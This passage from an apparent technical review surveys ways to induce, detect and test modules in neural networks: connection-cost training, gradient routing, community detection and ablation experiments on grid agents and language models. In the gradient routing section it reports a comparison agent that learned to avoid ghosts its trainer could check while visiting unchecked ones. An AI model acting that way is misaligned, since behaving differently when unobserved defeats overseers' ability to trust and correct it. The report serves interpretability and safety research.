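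As the penalty grew in the obstacle tasks, performance fell and the networks relied more on the position of the goal and less on the positions of the obstacles, until they used only the goal. An even stronger penalty made training collapse, and the networks lost both their return and their sparse structure. Only a limited range of penalty strengths was therefore useful, and the team had to search for it in each task.

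### Where the method came from

The positions, the distance penalty and the swaps all come from brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) developed for supervised learning in *Seeing is Believing*. In a brain, a long connection takes energy, space and time. In an ordinary artificial network, by contrast, reordering the neurons in a layer changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties, so nothing in training keeps neurons that work together close to each other. Earlier researchers had penalized connections in tiny networks that they evolved rather than trained. Liu and colleagues made the idea work with gradient descent, using a penalty of $d_{ij}|w_{ij}|$ for each connection. Soligo and colleagues later added the logarithm and the offset $d_s$.

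In one of the 2023 experiments, a network had to compute two formulas that used different inputs, and it split into two parallel parts with no connections between them. Performance usually dropped only slightly. Accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, although the error on one of the formula tasks rose about tenfold from a very low base.

Modules that look separate in a diagram may not do separate jobs. In the same work, a network trained to add numbers modulo 59 formed three visibly separate modules, but all three worked on the same problem. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the network combines the modules' outputs by voting. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of only one millionth to the starting weights noticeably changed the layout of the later part of the final network, though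 the modules mostly stayed in place and the network kept its overall tree shape.

Also in 2023, Achterberg and colleagues gave the units of a recurrent network positions in space and penalised long connections, which produced sparse, modular networks that still performed well. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, extended this design with the measured positions and activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. They compared eleven versions on three decision tasks. One of the strongest performers had comparatively weak modules, and one of the most modular networks did poorly on two of the tasks, so a designer who wants both modularity and good performance has to measure each.

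### Other ways to induce modules

A connection cost leaves the network to find its own division of labour. Gradient routing lets the experimenter choose the division in advance. In ordinary training, each example produces an error signal that travels backwards through the network and changes every weight that contributed to the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply this signal by a factor $\alpha$ on each link that it crosses:

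$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $v$ is a point in the network, and the sum runs over the points $u$ that $v$ feeds directly. Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary training. Setting some to 0 for a given example stops that example from changing the parts of the network upstream of those links. The network's outputs stay the same, since only the learning signal changes.

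The group, which included Alex Turner, tested the method on an agent in a 5 × 5 grid with a diamond on one square and a ghost on another. They wanted the agent to go to the diamond. The trainer could see which square the agent had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares the trainer could check. The policy network contained two smaller networks, a diamond expert and a ghost expert, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the trainer saw an episode end at the diamond, only the diamond expert learned from it, and the gate learned to favour that expert. The ghost expert learned from observed visits to the ghost. All other episodes updated the whole network as usual.

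After training, the group used the diamond expert alone. It performed fairly well even when the trainer could check only 1% of squares, and at 5% it matched agents trained with six times as much oversight but without routing. One of those comparison agents earned a reward for every ending except an observed visit to the ghost. It learned to avoid ghosts the trainer could check and to visit nearby ones the trainer could not.

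These experts are closer to goals than the axis modules are, because each steers towards an outcome. But the designers supplied the two experts, the gate and the labels, so the experiment shows that training can put two goals in separate places. It doesn't show how to discover that an agent has two goals. Cloud and colleagues also point out that the method needs the rest of the policy to behave coherently on its own, which it generally won't.

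Noise can induce modules without any labels. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained a network to compute four unrelated functions of four separate inputs. With no noise, or with noise of constant size, the network mixed the inputs together. When the noise in each neuron grew with the neuron's activity, the wiring separated into four modules. The team then replaced the noise with a penalty that has much the same effect:

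$$L_{WA}=\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}(w^{ij}_l)^2\,(h^{i}_l)^2,$$

where $h^i_l$ is the activity of the neuron that sends the signal. Constant noise fails because, in the simple networks that they analysed, it amounts to an ordinary penalty on squared weights. That penalty stays the same if the network rotates its activations, so mixing two signals costs nothing extra. The activity-dependent penalty does make mixing expensive. It comes with a serious limit, however, since the number of training examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task.

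In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) instead divided a recurrent network into two equal groups before training. They penalised the mutual information between the groups, a measure of how strongly the activity of one depends statistically on the activity of the other. A second network, trained alongside the first, estimated this quantity. The task was to remember two independent bits, each switched on or off by its own pulses. With the penalty, each group largely specialised in one bit, and an index of specialisation from 0 to 1 averaged 0.62, compared with 0.07 without the penalty. All 20 networks in each condition learned the task.

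### Whether ordinary agents have such modules

None of these methods shows that an agent trained in the usual way has modules. A penalty on mixing tends to reduce mixing, but anyone studying a finished agent wants to know whether modules form without the penalty.

Most direct comparisons suggest that ordinary training does not reliably produce separate modules. The agents that Soligo et al. trained without a penalty had significantly less isolated modules than any of the penalised agents, and fewer than 3% of the unpenalised agents' weights were close to zero. Qian et al. and Tomoda et al. trained ordinary networks on tasks that divide perfectly into independent parts, and the networks solved them without forming matching modules. Those two studies used supervised learning, but they make it hard to argue that an agent must be modular just because its task is.

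In an appendix, the team describes training the MiniGrid agents without the pruning step. They kept the penalty on during fine-tuning, because switching it off let all the weights grow again and damaged the modules. In the main experiments, pruning had fixed the deleted weights at zero, so they could not grow back. Ordinary PPO training therefore seems to make a modular network less modular.

The sceptic's case is weaker for modules that don't line up with neurons. All these comparisons are based on the wiring or the activity of single neurons, and Saha and colleagues found separable functions in tanh networks that could not be detected at all by testing single neurons. Tomoda and colleagues' memory network also uses tanh. A network that mixes four signals and later unmixes them may still carry each one along its own direction in activation space. If so, a penalty on individual weights may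 partly be moving existing functions onto separate neurons. Someone could test this by searching for separable directions in the unpenalised MiniGrid agents, which Soligo and colleagues did not do.

"Ordinary training" also covers many different methods. Qian and colleagues found that dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training, encourages modular wiring too. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies that found partial modularity in networks trained by standard methods.

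The induced modules also depend on the task. The identity of the correct key stayed shared because both modules needed it, and the same training produced only one module in Pong, where the agent moves along a single axis. When Qian and colleagues changed their task so that two of the four inputs had to be combined at the start, the first layer formed three modules and the later layers formed four. Penalties like these can reveal how a problem divides, but an agent trained without them may solve it in some other way.

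A penalised agent is therefore a poor stand-in for an ordinary one. It has at most about a tenth as many parameters, and in the obstacle tasks it ignores information that a better agent would use. It might also learn a different goal. If two features of the environment predict reward during training, a penalty on connections should push the agent towards the one that takes less wiring to follow. In the cheese mazes, for example, going to the top right might take less wiring than finding the cheese.

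### The case for building modules in

Soligo and colleagues argue for training agents that people can inspect, instead of training opaque ones and trying to explain them afterwards. They don't claim that ordinary agents have these modules. Large networks have too many neurons to study one by one, and a single neuron rarely means much on its own. Decision trees and sets of logical rules are easier to read, but they take a lot of computation to train on complex problems, and a tree with thousands of branches is no more readable than a network. Adding a connection cost keeps the standard network and training algorithm, and gives the analyst a manageable number of parts. If those parts are independent enough, engineers could also verify each one separately.

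Cloud and colleagues make the related argument that developers may not need to understand a whole network if they can control the few mechanisms that matter most for safety. They also argue that it may be easier to decide during training where a capability goes than to find it later.

This is a reasonable case for future agents, and it would hold even if ordinary agents had no modules. The method offers little to someone who has to examine an existing agent and can't retrain it. It also reduces performance too much for some uses, since few developers would give up more than a tenth of an agent's return to make its structure clearer. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that this loss is a barrier to adoption and that they have tested the method only in simple environments. They suggest that a weaker penalty, which reduces performance less but leaves the modules less distinct, might still make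 a network easier to study with other methods.

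## Detecting modules by clustering weights and activations

Modules are easy to see in a diagram of a small policy network trained with a strong enough penalty. They are harder to see in larger or denser networks, where two people may draw the boundaries differently. To find the boundaries automatically, Soligo and colleagues started from community detection, which divides graphs into densely connected groups of nodes. They found that its most popular algorithm makes systematic mistakes on layered networks. Their fix works well on small agents trained with the penalty, although some of the measured improvement results from how they scored it.

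### Turning a network into a graph

The usual method represents the network as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. Each neuron is a node, and edges join neurons in neighbouring layers, weighted by the absolute value of their connection. For convolutional networks, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) uses whole channels as nodes and sums the absolute values of the filter weights linking each pair. Both graphs omit the signs of the connections.

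Suppose a tiny agent has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, which give its horizontal and vertical distance from a goal. Input $x$ feeds a hidden neuron $h_1$, which feeds a horizontal action $a_1$, and $y$ feeds $h_2$, which feeds a vertical action $a_2$. These four connections each have a weight of 1. A weak cross link from $x$ to $h_2$ has a weight of 0.2.

The modularity score $Q$, which Béna and Goodman used on their two-group network, has a general formula for any division of a graph:

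$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j).$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total weight of the edges at node $i$, and $m$ is the total weight of all edges in the graph. The last factor is 1 if the two nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The null model term, $k_ik_j/2m$, is the expected weight between the two nodes if edges are placed at random but each node keeps its total edge weight.

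In the tiny agent, $m$ is 4.2. If each chain is a group, the edges inside the groups have a combined weight of 4, which is 95.2% of the total. Each group has half of the total weight at the nodes, so random wiring would put $0.5^2+0.5^2$, or 50%, of the weight inside groups. Subtracting 0.5 from 0.952 gives a $Q$ of 0.452.

Finding the division with the highest $Q$ is much harder than scoring one, because the number of possible divisions grows very rapidly with the number of nodes. The Louvain algorithm approximates the best division in two phases, described in *Network-based drug repurposing for MYH9-related nephritis* (2026). Each node begins in its own group, and the algorithm moves nodes into neighbouring groups as long as this raises $Q$. It then collapses each group into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph until no move raises $Q$. Louvain is fast enough for graphs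 with millions of nodes, and the analyst doesn't have to choose the number of groups.

### Spectral clustering of ordinary networks

Filan and colleagues had already tried a different algorithm on image classifiers, most of them trained without anything meant to encourage modules. They scored a division into $k$ clusters $X_1,\dots,X_k$ by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}.$$

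The numerator is the weight of the edges that leave cluster $i$, and the denominator is the total weight at its nodes. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the probability that an edge leads out of its cluster, if we pick a cluster at random and then pick one of its edges with probability proportional to the edge's weight.

Spectral clustering finds a division with a low n-cut. It computes $k$ eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph, which give each neuron $k$ coordinates. Strongly connected neurons tend to end up close together. The k-means algorithm then uses these coordinates to sort the neurons into $k$ clusters. The team set $k$ to 12.

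Any uneven set of weights will have some clusters by chance, so the team shuffled the weights within every layer of 50 copies of each trained network and ran the same algorithm on the copies. Fully connected networks trained to recognise digits or items of clothing had lower n-cuts than all 50 of their shuffled copies in every run with dropout or without regularisation, both before and after pruning.

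The differences were small, however. After pruning, the digit networks trained with dropout had an average n-cut of 8.35, compared with 9.25 for their shuffled copies. This means that 70% of the sampled edges led out of their cluster, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. Without dropout or pruning, the figures were 84% and 85%. These networks have more structure than expected by chance, but they are far from being divided into separate modules.

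Learning seems to produce this structure. Networks trained on a set of random images too large to memorise were no easier to divide than their shuffled copies. On a smaller random set, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the images, and each was easier to divide than all of its shuffled copies. In another test, each picture contained two digits side by side. Networks that had to add the digits, and so could process the halves separately, were easier to divide than their shuffled copies by a wider margin than networks that saw two examples of the same digit.

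The result also had exceptions. Networks trained with an L1 penalty and then pruned were much harder to divide than their shuffled copies. On digits, their average n-cut was 10.1, against 2.7 for the copies. Small convolutional networks mostly failed to beat their shuffled copies. Six large networks trained on ImageNet photographs each beat at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but the margins could be tiny, such as 4.125 against 4.185. With an L2 penalty, which acts on squared weights, the n-cut sometimes fell almost to zero because a few neurons had become disconnected from the rest. The team retrained those networks, but a fully automatic procedure would have reported them as extremely modular.

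Soligo and colleagues give two reasons for not using spectral clustering: computing eigenvectors is impractical for large networks, and the analyst must fix the number of clusters in advance. The first concern is fair, although Filan and colleagues ran the algorithm on large image classifiers by treating channels as nodes. Qian and colleagues addressed the second in their noise experiments with a standard method, sorting the eigenvalues and using the position of the largest gap between consecutive values to set the number of modules.

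The choice of $k$ still matters for small agents. Filan and colleagues repeated their test on pruned networks with other values of $k$, and the results held for 4, 7 and 10 clusters. With two clusters, none of the 40 networks divided more cleanly than all of its shuffled copies. The grid agents that Soligo and colleagues trained have only two or three modules each, so at that scale a clean-looking division of an ordinary network could easily be due to chance.

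### Why Louvain breaks up layered networks

The null model in $Q$ allows an edge between any two nodes. *Robust Detection of Dynamic Community Structure in Networks* (2012) notes that this model is particularly useful when any pair could in theory be connected. A policy network doesn't meet that condition, because two inputs can never be connected to each other and an input can never be connected directly to an action. In the tiny agent, the null model assigns an expected weight of 0.14 to the edge between $x$ and $y$, and the same to the edge between $x$ and $a_2$.

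These impossible edges lower $Q$ when a module spans many layers. Take two separate chains of six neurons, with one neuron of each chain in every layer and a weight of 1 on each connection. The correct division treats each chain as a module and has a $Q$ of 0.5. Cutting each chain in half gives four modules and a $Q$ of 0.55. Even a search that always found the highest $Q$ would therefore split both chains, although they share no connections and neither has an internal boundary.

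Inputs cause a second problem. An input often feeds many hidden neurons and forms a dense patch with them, which raises $Q$ even though the patch spans only one layer of weights and cuts across the real modules. In "go to key", where both modules share the input for the correct key, plain Louvain could not separate the two modules in the first layer.

One possible remedy is to change the null model. Giving the edges a direction isn't enough because, according to *Community detection for directed networks revisited using bimodularity* (2025), the usual version of modularity for directed graphs gives an edge the same score whichever way it points, as long as the nodes' edge totals stay the same. In *Community detection in directed acyclic graphs*, Speidel, Takaguchi and Masuda (2015) built a null model for graphs in which edges only run from higher layers to lower ones. If no edge skips a layer,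 their formula sets the expected number of edges between layers that aren't neighbours to zero. For the two six-neuron chains, the whole chains correctly score higher, at 0.5 against 0.4 for the halved chains.

Yet on citation networks and other real graphs, Speidel and colleagues found that partitions that maximised ordinary modularity scored almost as well on their new measure. This result may not carry over to policy networks, whose connections don't skip layers the way citations do when a paper cites much older work. Soligo and colleagues kept the ordinary null model and corrected Louvain's output instead.

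### The extended Louvain algorithm

The repaired algorithm uses two graphs. One has the weights as edges, as before. For the other, the team runs the agent for 10,000 episodes, records the activations, and uses the correlation between each pair of neurons as the edge. This second graph can directly link neurons several layers apart, so the null model's assumption does less harm. Activations also show how much each neuron varies, which weights don't. This matters because a small weight from a neuron that varies a lot may matter more than a large weight from one that hardly changes.

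The algorithm has four steps:

1. Leave out the input neurons and run Louvain on both graphs.
2. In each graph, add every input to the group with which it has the strongest connection.
3. Score the weight-based partition by adding its isolation to its correlation alignment.
4. Try merging each pair of adjacent modules in the weight-based partition, carry out the merge that raises the score most, and repeat until no merge raises it.

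The isolation of a module $C$ is the share of its connection weight that stays inside it:

$$I(C)=\frac{W_{\text{int}}}{W_{\text{int}}+W_{\text{ext}}}.$$

A partition's isolation is the average isolation of its modules, or 0 if it has only one module. Without that exception, merging everything into one module would always give a perfect score of 1.

Correlation alignment measures how well the modules from the weights match those from the activity. It uses the Adjusted Rand Index (ARI), which counts the pairs of neurons that both partitions put together and corrects for chance:

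$$\text{ARI}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}-E}{\tfrac12\left[\sum_i\binom{s_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{f_j}{2}\right]-E},\qquad E=\frac{\sum_i\binom{s_i}{2}\sum_j\binom{f_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}.$$

Here $s_i$ and $f_j$ are the module sizes in the two partitions, $n_{ij}$ is the number of neurons that modules $i$ and $j$ share, and $n$ is the total number of neurons. The index is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for random ones. This is the standard formula. Soligo and colleagues printed a different one, which must be a misprint because it would divide by zero whenever the two partitions agreed perfectly.

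Without its inputs, the tiny agent splits into two unconnected pairs, $h_1$–$a_1$ and $h_2$–$a_2$. In step 2, $x$ joins the first pair because its link to $h_1$ is five times as strong as its link to $h_2$, and $y$ joins the second. Each module then has an internal weight of 2 and an external weight of 0.2, so its isolation is $2/2.2=0.909$.

Now suppose that the activations group $h_2$ with the first chain, leaving $y$ and $a_2$ as the other group. The weights put 6 pairs of neurons together and the activations put 7 together, and they agree on 4. By chance they would agree on $6\times7/15=2.8$, so the index is

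$$\frac{4-2.8}{6.5-2.8}=0.324.$$

Disagreement about a single neuron lowers the index from 1 to about a third, which shows how heavily it penalizes small mismatches in small networks. The total score is 1.233. Merging the two modules would reduce both parts of the score to 0, so the algorithm stops and reports the two chains.

Merging corrects Louvain's mistake of splitting each six-neuron chain in half. The four halves have an isolation of 0.67 and, if the activity of the neurons in each chain varies together, an alignment of 0.42, for a total of 1.09. Rejoining one chain raises the total to 1.50, and rejoining the other raises it to the maximum of 2.

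### How much the repair helps

The team tested each part of the algorithm on ten training runs in each of the three grid tasks, at eight penalty strengths from 0.01 to 0.15. These are the averages over all the strengths:

| Method | Isolation | Correlation alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Louvain | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Inputs left out at first | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Merging | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.63 |

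Soligo and colleagues report that merging improved isolation by 16.8% and alignment by 33.7%. These are percentage points on a scale from 0 to 1; in relative terms, alignment more than doubled. Leaving out the inputs as well raised isolation by another 2.4 points but lowered alignment by 1.6.

The benchmark is partly circular, because the merging step accepts a merge only if it raises isolation plus alignment, and the team then judged the result by those same two measures. Some improvement over plain Louvain was therefore guaranteed. Merging also tends to raise isolation in any network, because connections between the merged modules become internal. The scores show that plain Louvain's modules could be improved a lot by these measures, but not whether the new boundaries are correct. The team's diagrams are better evidence of that, since plain Louvain visibly splits pathways that the repaired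 version keeps whole. A stronger benchmark would use networks whose modules the researchers had built in themselves.

Most of the lost alignment came from "go to key". There, leaving out the inputs lowered alignment from 0.62 to 0.40 at a penalty of 0.03 but raised it from 0.29 to 0.65 at a penalty of 0.15. The team chose to leave the inputs out, despite the slightly lower average alignment, because they didn't trust alignment at weak penalties.

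Alignment measures how closely a partition matches the activity-based one, but in a densely connected network, activity doesn't separate into clear groups either. The activity-based partition also sometimes contains the same mistake with inputs that the repair was meant to fix, and a method can then score well by reproducing it.

Ordinary agents are trained without a penalty, which leaves their networks the most densely connected, so alignment is least informative for them. The benchmark doesn't include any such networks, and at its weakest penalty the full method's alignment averages only 0.24. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* scores structure and function separately, without treating either partition as the correct one, but two high values of $Q$ could come from entirely different groups of neurons.

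### Limits of the partitions

Louvain considers nodes in random order, so different runs can give different answers. In the grid agents, the team noticed that the numbering of the modules changed between networks for this reason. The boundaries can also move, because many different partitions of a graph may have nearly the same $Q$. Pozo Montaño and Taboh (2026), in *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective*, list this among the known problems of community detection, along with the resolution limit, the tendency of modularity to overlook communities that are small compared with the whole graph. Louvain can also produce communities that are only sparsely connected inside, and *Improving Fine-Tuning with Latent Cluster Correction* (2025) recommends the Leiden algorithm, a later version that prevents this. An analyst who uses Louvain should at least run it several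 times and keep only the boundaries that recur.

Both Louvain and spectral clustering put each neuron in exactly one module, so they have to assign the shared input in "go to key" to one of the two movement modules, which makes both modules less isolated. Hidden neurons can also serve two functions. Saha and colleagues found functions in vision and language models that separate by direction but not by neuron, so no partition of neurons could represent them correctly. Methods that divide a network's parameters instead of its neurons can let modules overlap.

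Networks that compute the same function can also have different graphs. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying all the weights into such a neuron by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 doesn't change the network's behavior. Doing this to $h_2$ in the tiny agent lowers isolation from 0.909 to 0.667. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to be easier to divide, they rescaled neurons to a common standard so that this kind of change couldn't improve the score. A connection cost during training also limits the problem because it penalizes lopsided weights.

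The repaired algorithm will normally report at least two modules, because a single module has an isolation of 0 by definition. It would probably divide the Pong agent too, although the team could see only one module in it. Shuffling the weights, as Filan and colleagues did, would show with little computation how high the scores go by chance.

Some modules may be too faint for any algorithm to find. In a random graph with two equal communities, let $k_{\text{in}}$ be the average number of edges from a node to its own community and $k_{\text{out}}$ the average number to the other one. Common sense suggests that the communities are detectable whenever $k_{\text{in}}$ is larger. In fact, no method does better than guessing unless

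$$k_{\text{in}}-k_{\text{out}}>\sqrt{k_{\text{in}}+k_{\text{out}}}.$$

With 16 edges per node, more than 10 of a node's edges must therefore stay inside its community. *Detectability threshold in weighted modular networks* (Radicchi, Silva and colleagues, 2025) shows that uneven edge weights make communities harder to detect. If the weights follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, the required difference between the number of edges inside and outside the community grows by a factor of √2, and nearly 11 of the 16 edges must stay inside.

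Before pruning, a fully connected network has every possible connection between neighbouring layers, so its modules can be detected only from the sizes of the weights. By Radicchi and colleagues' formula for this kind of community, a network with 64 connections per neuron and exponentially distributed weights has detectable modules only if the average weight inside them is about 42% larger than the average weight between them. This is only a rough guide for policy networks, because the theory assumes that any two nodes can be connected.

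They also found that weights which carry no information about the communities act as noise and are better ignored. Trained weights do seem to carry some of this information. When Filan and colleagues shuffled the surviving weights in pruned networks but kept the pattern of connections, the networks became harder to divide into communities.

Computing requirements are a smaller worry for now. On these agents, the running time of Louvain and the merging step grew roughly in proportion to the number of connections. Running the agent to collect activations took much longer than either, and 10,000 episodes filled the memory of a 24-gigabyte graphics card, even though each hidden layer had only 32 neurons.

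### Communities inside language models

Community detection has had mixed results on much larger networks that were not trained to be modular. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) studied three Llama models. They used components that the architecture already defines as modules, rather than groups of neurons found by an algorithm. They pruned the models to find which components mattered for which test datasets, and linked each dataset to the cognitive skills it requires. They then built a network with strong edges between components that support similar skills, and used Louvain to sort the components into communities.

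Each community had its own distinctive mix of skills. When the researchers clustered the skills, the groups matched poorly with the categories psychologists use, such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition, no matter how much of the model was pruned. Retraining only the community associated with a set of skills changed the weights more than retraining an equal number of random components, but it gave no clear gain in accuracy, and retraining everything worked best. The communities therefore reflect something real about how the models use their components, but they are not specialised modules. The retraining result is stronger evidence for this than the mismatch with psychology, because there is no strong reason to expect a language model to divide its work the way psychologists divide human thought.

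Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, got more specific results by defining edges differently. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million pieces of text and estimated each neuron's influence on the predicted next word by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the prediction's log-probability. For each text, they selected the top five neurons in every layer. They connected two neurons with an edge if both were selected for the same text far more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They then ran the Leiden algorithm at six settings, from coarse to fine, and pooled the results, so a neuron could belong to several communities.

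Some neurons were influential almost everywhere, like the widely connected inputs that distort Louvain clustering in policy networks. The team corrected for how widely influential each neuron was when computing the edges, and removed 17 neurons that were among the most influential for more than a fifth of the texts.

One of these communities makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". The team kept six of its neurons and four of the nearly always active neurons, and switched off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers. The predictions hardly changed on most texts ending in "an". Removing the six neurons changed most predictions substantially. Other communities handle plurals, closing brackets or addition.

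This model was trained without a penalty on its connections, so community detection can find groups of neurons that work together even when training doesn't encourage modules. But the communities account for only a small part of what the model does. On new texts, they accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of cases, and of twelve or more layers in 3.3%.

The same procedure could be applied to a policy network, with observations in place of texts and the chosen action in place of the next word. It would need adjusting for small agents, because the top five neurons are a tiny fraction of the 14,336 in one of Llama's layers but nearly a sixth of a 32-neuron layer.

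## Testing what a detected module does

Community detection sorts neurons into groups but doesn't show what the groups do. Even highly active neurons can have no effect on behaviour. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes two agents trained on the Atari game Freeway, each with only four or five active neurons in one layer. Removing those neurons cut one agent's reward from 20.8 to 0 but the other's only from 22.0 to 21.9, a difference that no one could have predicted from the neurons' activity alone.

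A detected module is only a candidate until an intervention shows that it has a specific effect. Disabling it should remove one behaviour and leave the others intact, and disabling a random group of the same size should not have the same effect. If disabling ten neurons stops a robot from turning left, but disabling almost any other ten does too, then left turns are easily disrupted and the module's boundary does not separate the neurons responsible for them from the rest.

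### Disabling and reversing modules in the grid agents

Soligo and colleagues tested the modules in three example networks, one trained on the 3D obstacle task and two on "go to key". They edited each module in two ways. Negative saturation sets all its parameters to −50, which is meant to disable it. Negation reverses the sign of every parameter, which is meant to make it act wrongly. They ran each edited agent for 10,000 episodes and recorded how often it moved along each axis, and whether each move ended the episode in success, ended it in failure or let it continue.

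| Network | Module's axis | Share of moves on that axis, before and after saturation | Return before | Return, saturated | Return, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D obstacles, $\lambda_{cc}=0.06$ | Forward-backward | 36.1% → 6.3% | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| | Left-right | 42.6% → 6.2% | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| | Up-down | 21.3% → 6.0% | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Go to key, $\lambda_{cc}=0.12$ | Up-down | 51.0% → 2.4% | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
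| | Left-right | 49.0% → 3.0% | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Go to key, $\lambda_{cc}=0.02$ | Up-down | 50.1% → 4.8% | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| | Left-right | 49.9% → 28.0% | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

Saturating the forward-backward module in the 3D network cut moves along that axis by 83%, by the team's figures, and saturating the up-down module in the strongly penalised "go to key" network cut its moves by 95%. In the less penalised network, the two modules' own axes fell by 91% and 42%. (The frequencies in the table give 82% and 44% for the first and last of these.)

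Saturating and negating a module affect an agent differently because of how a policy network chooses actions. Suppose a key is to the left, and the left-right module gives "left" a score of 2 and "right" a score of −2. The network turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so an action with a score of −50 almost never happens. Saturation ideally pushes both scores down that far, so the agent moves only up and down. Negation ideally swaps the scores, so the agent still moves along the left-right axis, but away from the key. Consistent with this, saturating the up-down module in the strongly penalised "go to key" network almost eliminated up-down moves, while negating it raised them from 51% to 99% of all moves.

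The ratio of successes to failures among those up-down moves was 37:1 in the intact network, 9:1 after saturation and 1:103 after negation. With the network negated, the agent was probably stuck rather than repeatedly choosing the wrong key. An episode that reaches the 100-step limit has one failure in about 100 moves, and 1.03% of the negated network's up-down moves ended in failure, so nearly all of these failures were probably timeouts.

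Soligo and colleagues describe negation as the more harmful edit, but in the less penalised network, saturation lowered the return more than negation did. The modules in that network are less separate, so extreme values from a saturated module may have leaked into the other one. The effect of negation also depends on the network's depth. With tanh neurons and no bias terms, negating the weights in one layer flips the sign of that layer's output. Negating a module with three layers of weights therefore flips the sign of its final output, but with two or four layers the sign changes cancel and the output stays the same.

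The evidence that other behaviours survive is weaker than it looks. The team points out that saturating a module in the obstacle tasks did not raise the proportion of moves that ended in failure, and concludes that the remaining modules could still make good decisions. But the edited agents also took much longer to finish. With the forward-backward module saturated, the published frequencies imply that the average episode grew from about 3 moves to about 25. The proportion of moves ending in failure fell from 8.9% to 2.4%, while the proportion of episodes ending in failure rose from 23% to 60%. Much of that rise is unavoidable, because an agent that can't move forwards can't reach most goals. A better test would count only episodes where the goal could be reached along the surviving axes.

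The team reports no comparison with random groups of neurons. Each module includes the output neurons for its own actions, so setting the weights into "up" and "down" to −50 should suppress those actions whatever the module's hidden neurons do. A fair control would combine the same output neurons with randomly chosen hidden ones. However, the fall of only 42% in one network shows that a large effect isn't guaranteed.

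### Comparisons with random groups

Earlier work on image classifiers already used the random-group control. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which also appeared as *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hod, Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering to group neurons and then split each cluster by layer. They disconnected one group at a time and measured the drop in accuracy, then did the same to 19 random groups of equal size from the same layer. A group with no special role has a 5% chance of causing the largest drop of the 20.

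To combine the results for a whole network, they gave each of its $n$ groups a percentile $p_i$, with low values for the most damaging groups, and calculated

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i.$$

Clustering whole networks by their weights gave scores of 2.13 for fully connected digit classifiers and 2.54 for a large network trained on ImageNet photographs. Random groups would score about 0.98, so clustering found more groups of high importance than chance would.

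But the typical group was not always important. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, disconnecting a group found by the same method did less damage on average than disconnecting a random one. It also didn't usually affect some classes of image much more than others, and in most of the networks, disconnecting random groups had more selective effects. In a test of visual features, however, the team generated an image to excite each whole group as strongly as possible, and the detected groups responded more strongly than random ones in most of the networks. Hod and colleagues present the method as a way to screen for groups worth studying, since it doesn't identify what a group does.

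A more demanding control compares a module with groups of neurons known to be important for other tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they found the most important 0.1% of neurons and replaced their activations with values from an altered problem that had a different answer. Across six models, this cut accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Since every group was important for some task, general importance can't explain the gap. The gap was smaller for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9% within the domain and 2.0% outside it.

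In the grid agents, each module can similarly serve as a control for the others. Saturating either the up-down or the left-right module mainly suppresses moves along that module's own axis. This double dissociation favours the modular account, but the shares of moves must add up to 100%, so a fall on one axis automatically raises the combined share of the others.

### Starting from a function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, worked in the opposite direction. They chose a function and then searched a trained network for the weights that perform it. The network's weights $w_i$ stay frozen, and each is multiplied by a mask value $b_i$ of 0 or 1. Training adjusts a number $l_i$ for each weight, which sets the probability of keeping it, to minimise

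$$L_{\text{target}}(w\odot b)+\alpha\sum_i l_i.$$

The first term of the objective is the error on the chosen function, and the second favours removing weights the function doesn't need. The method masks weights rather than neurons because several functions can pass signals through the same neuron while using different weights.

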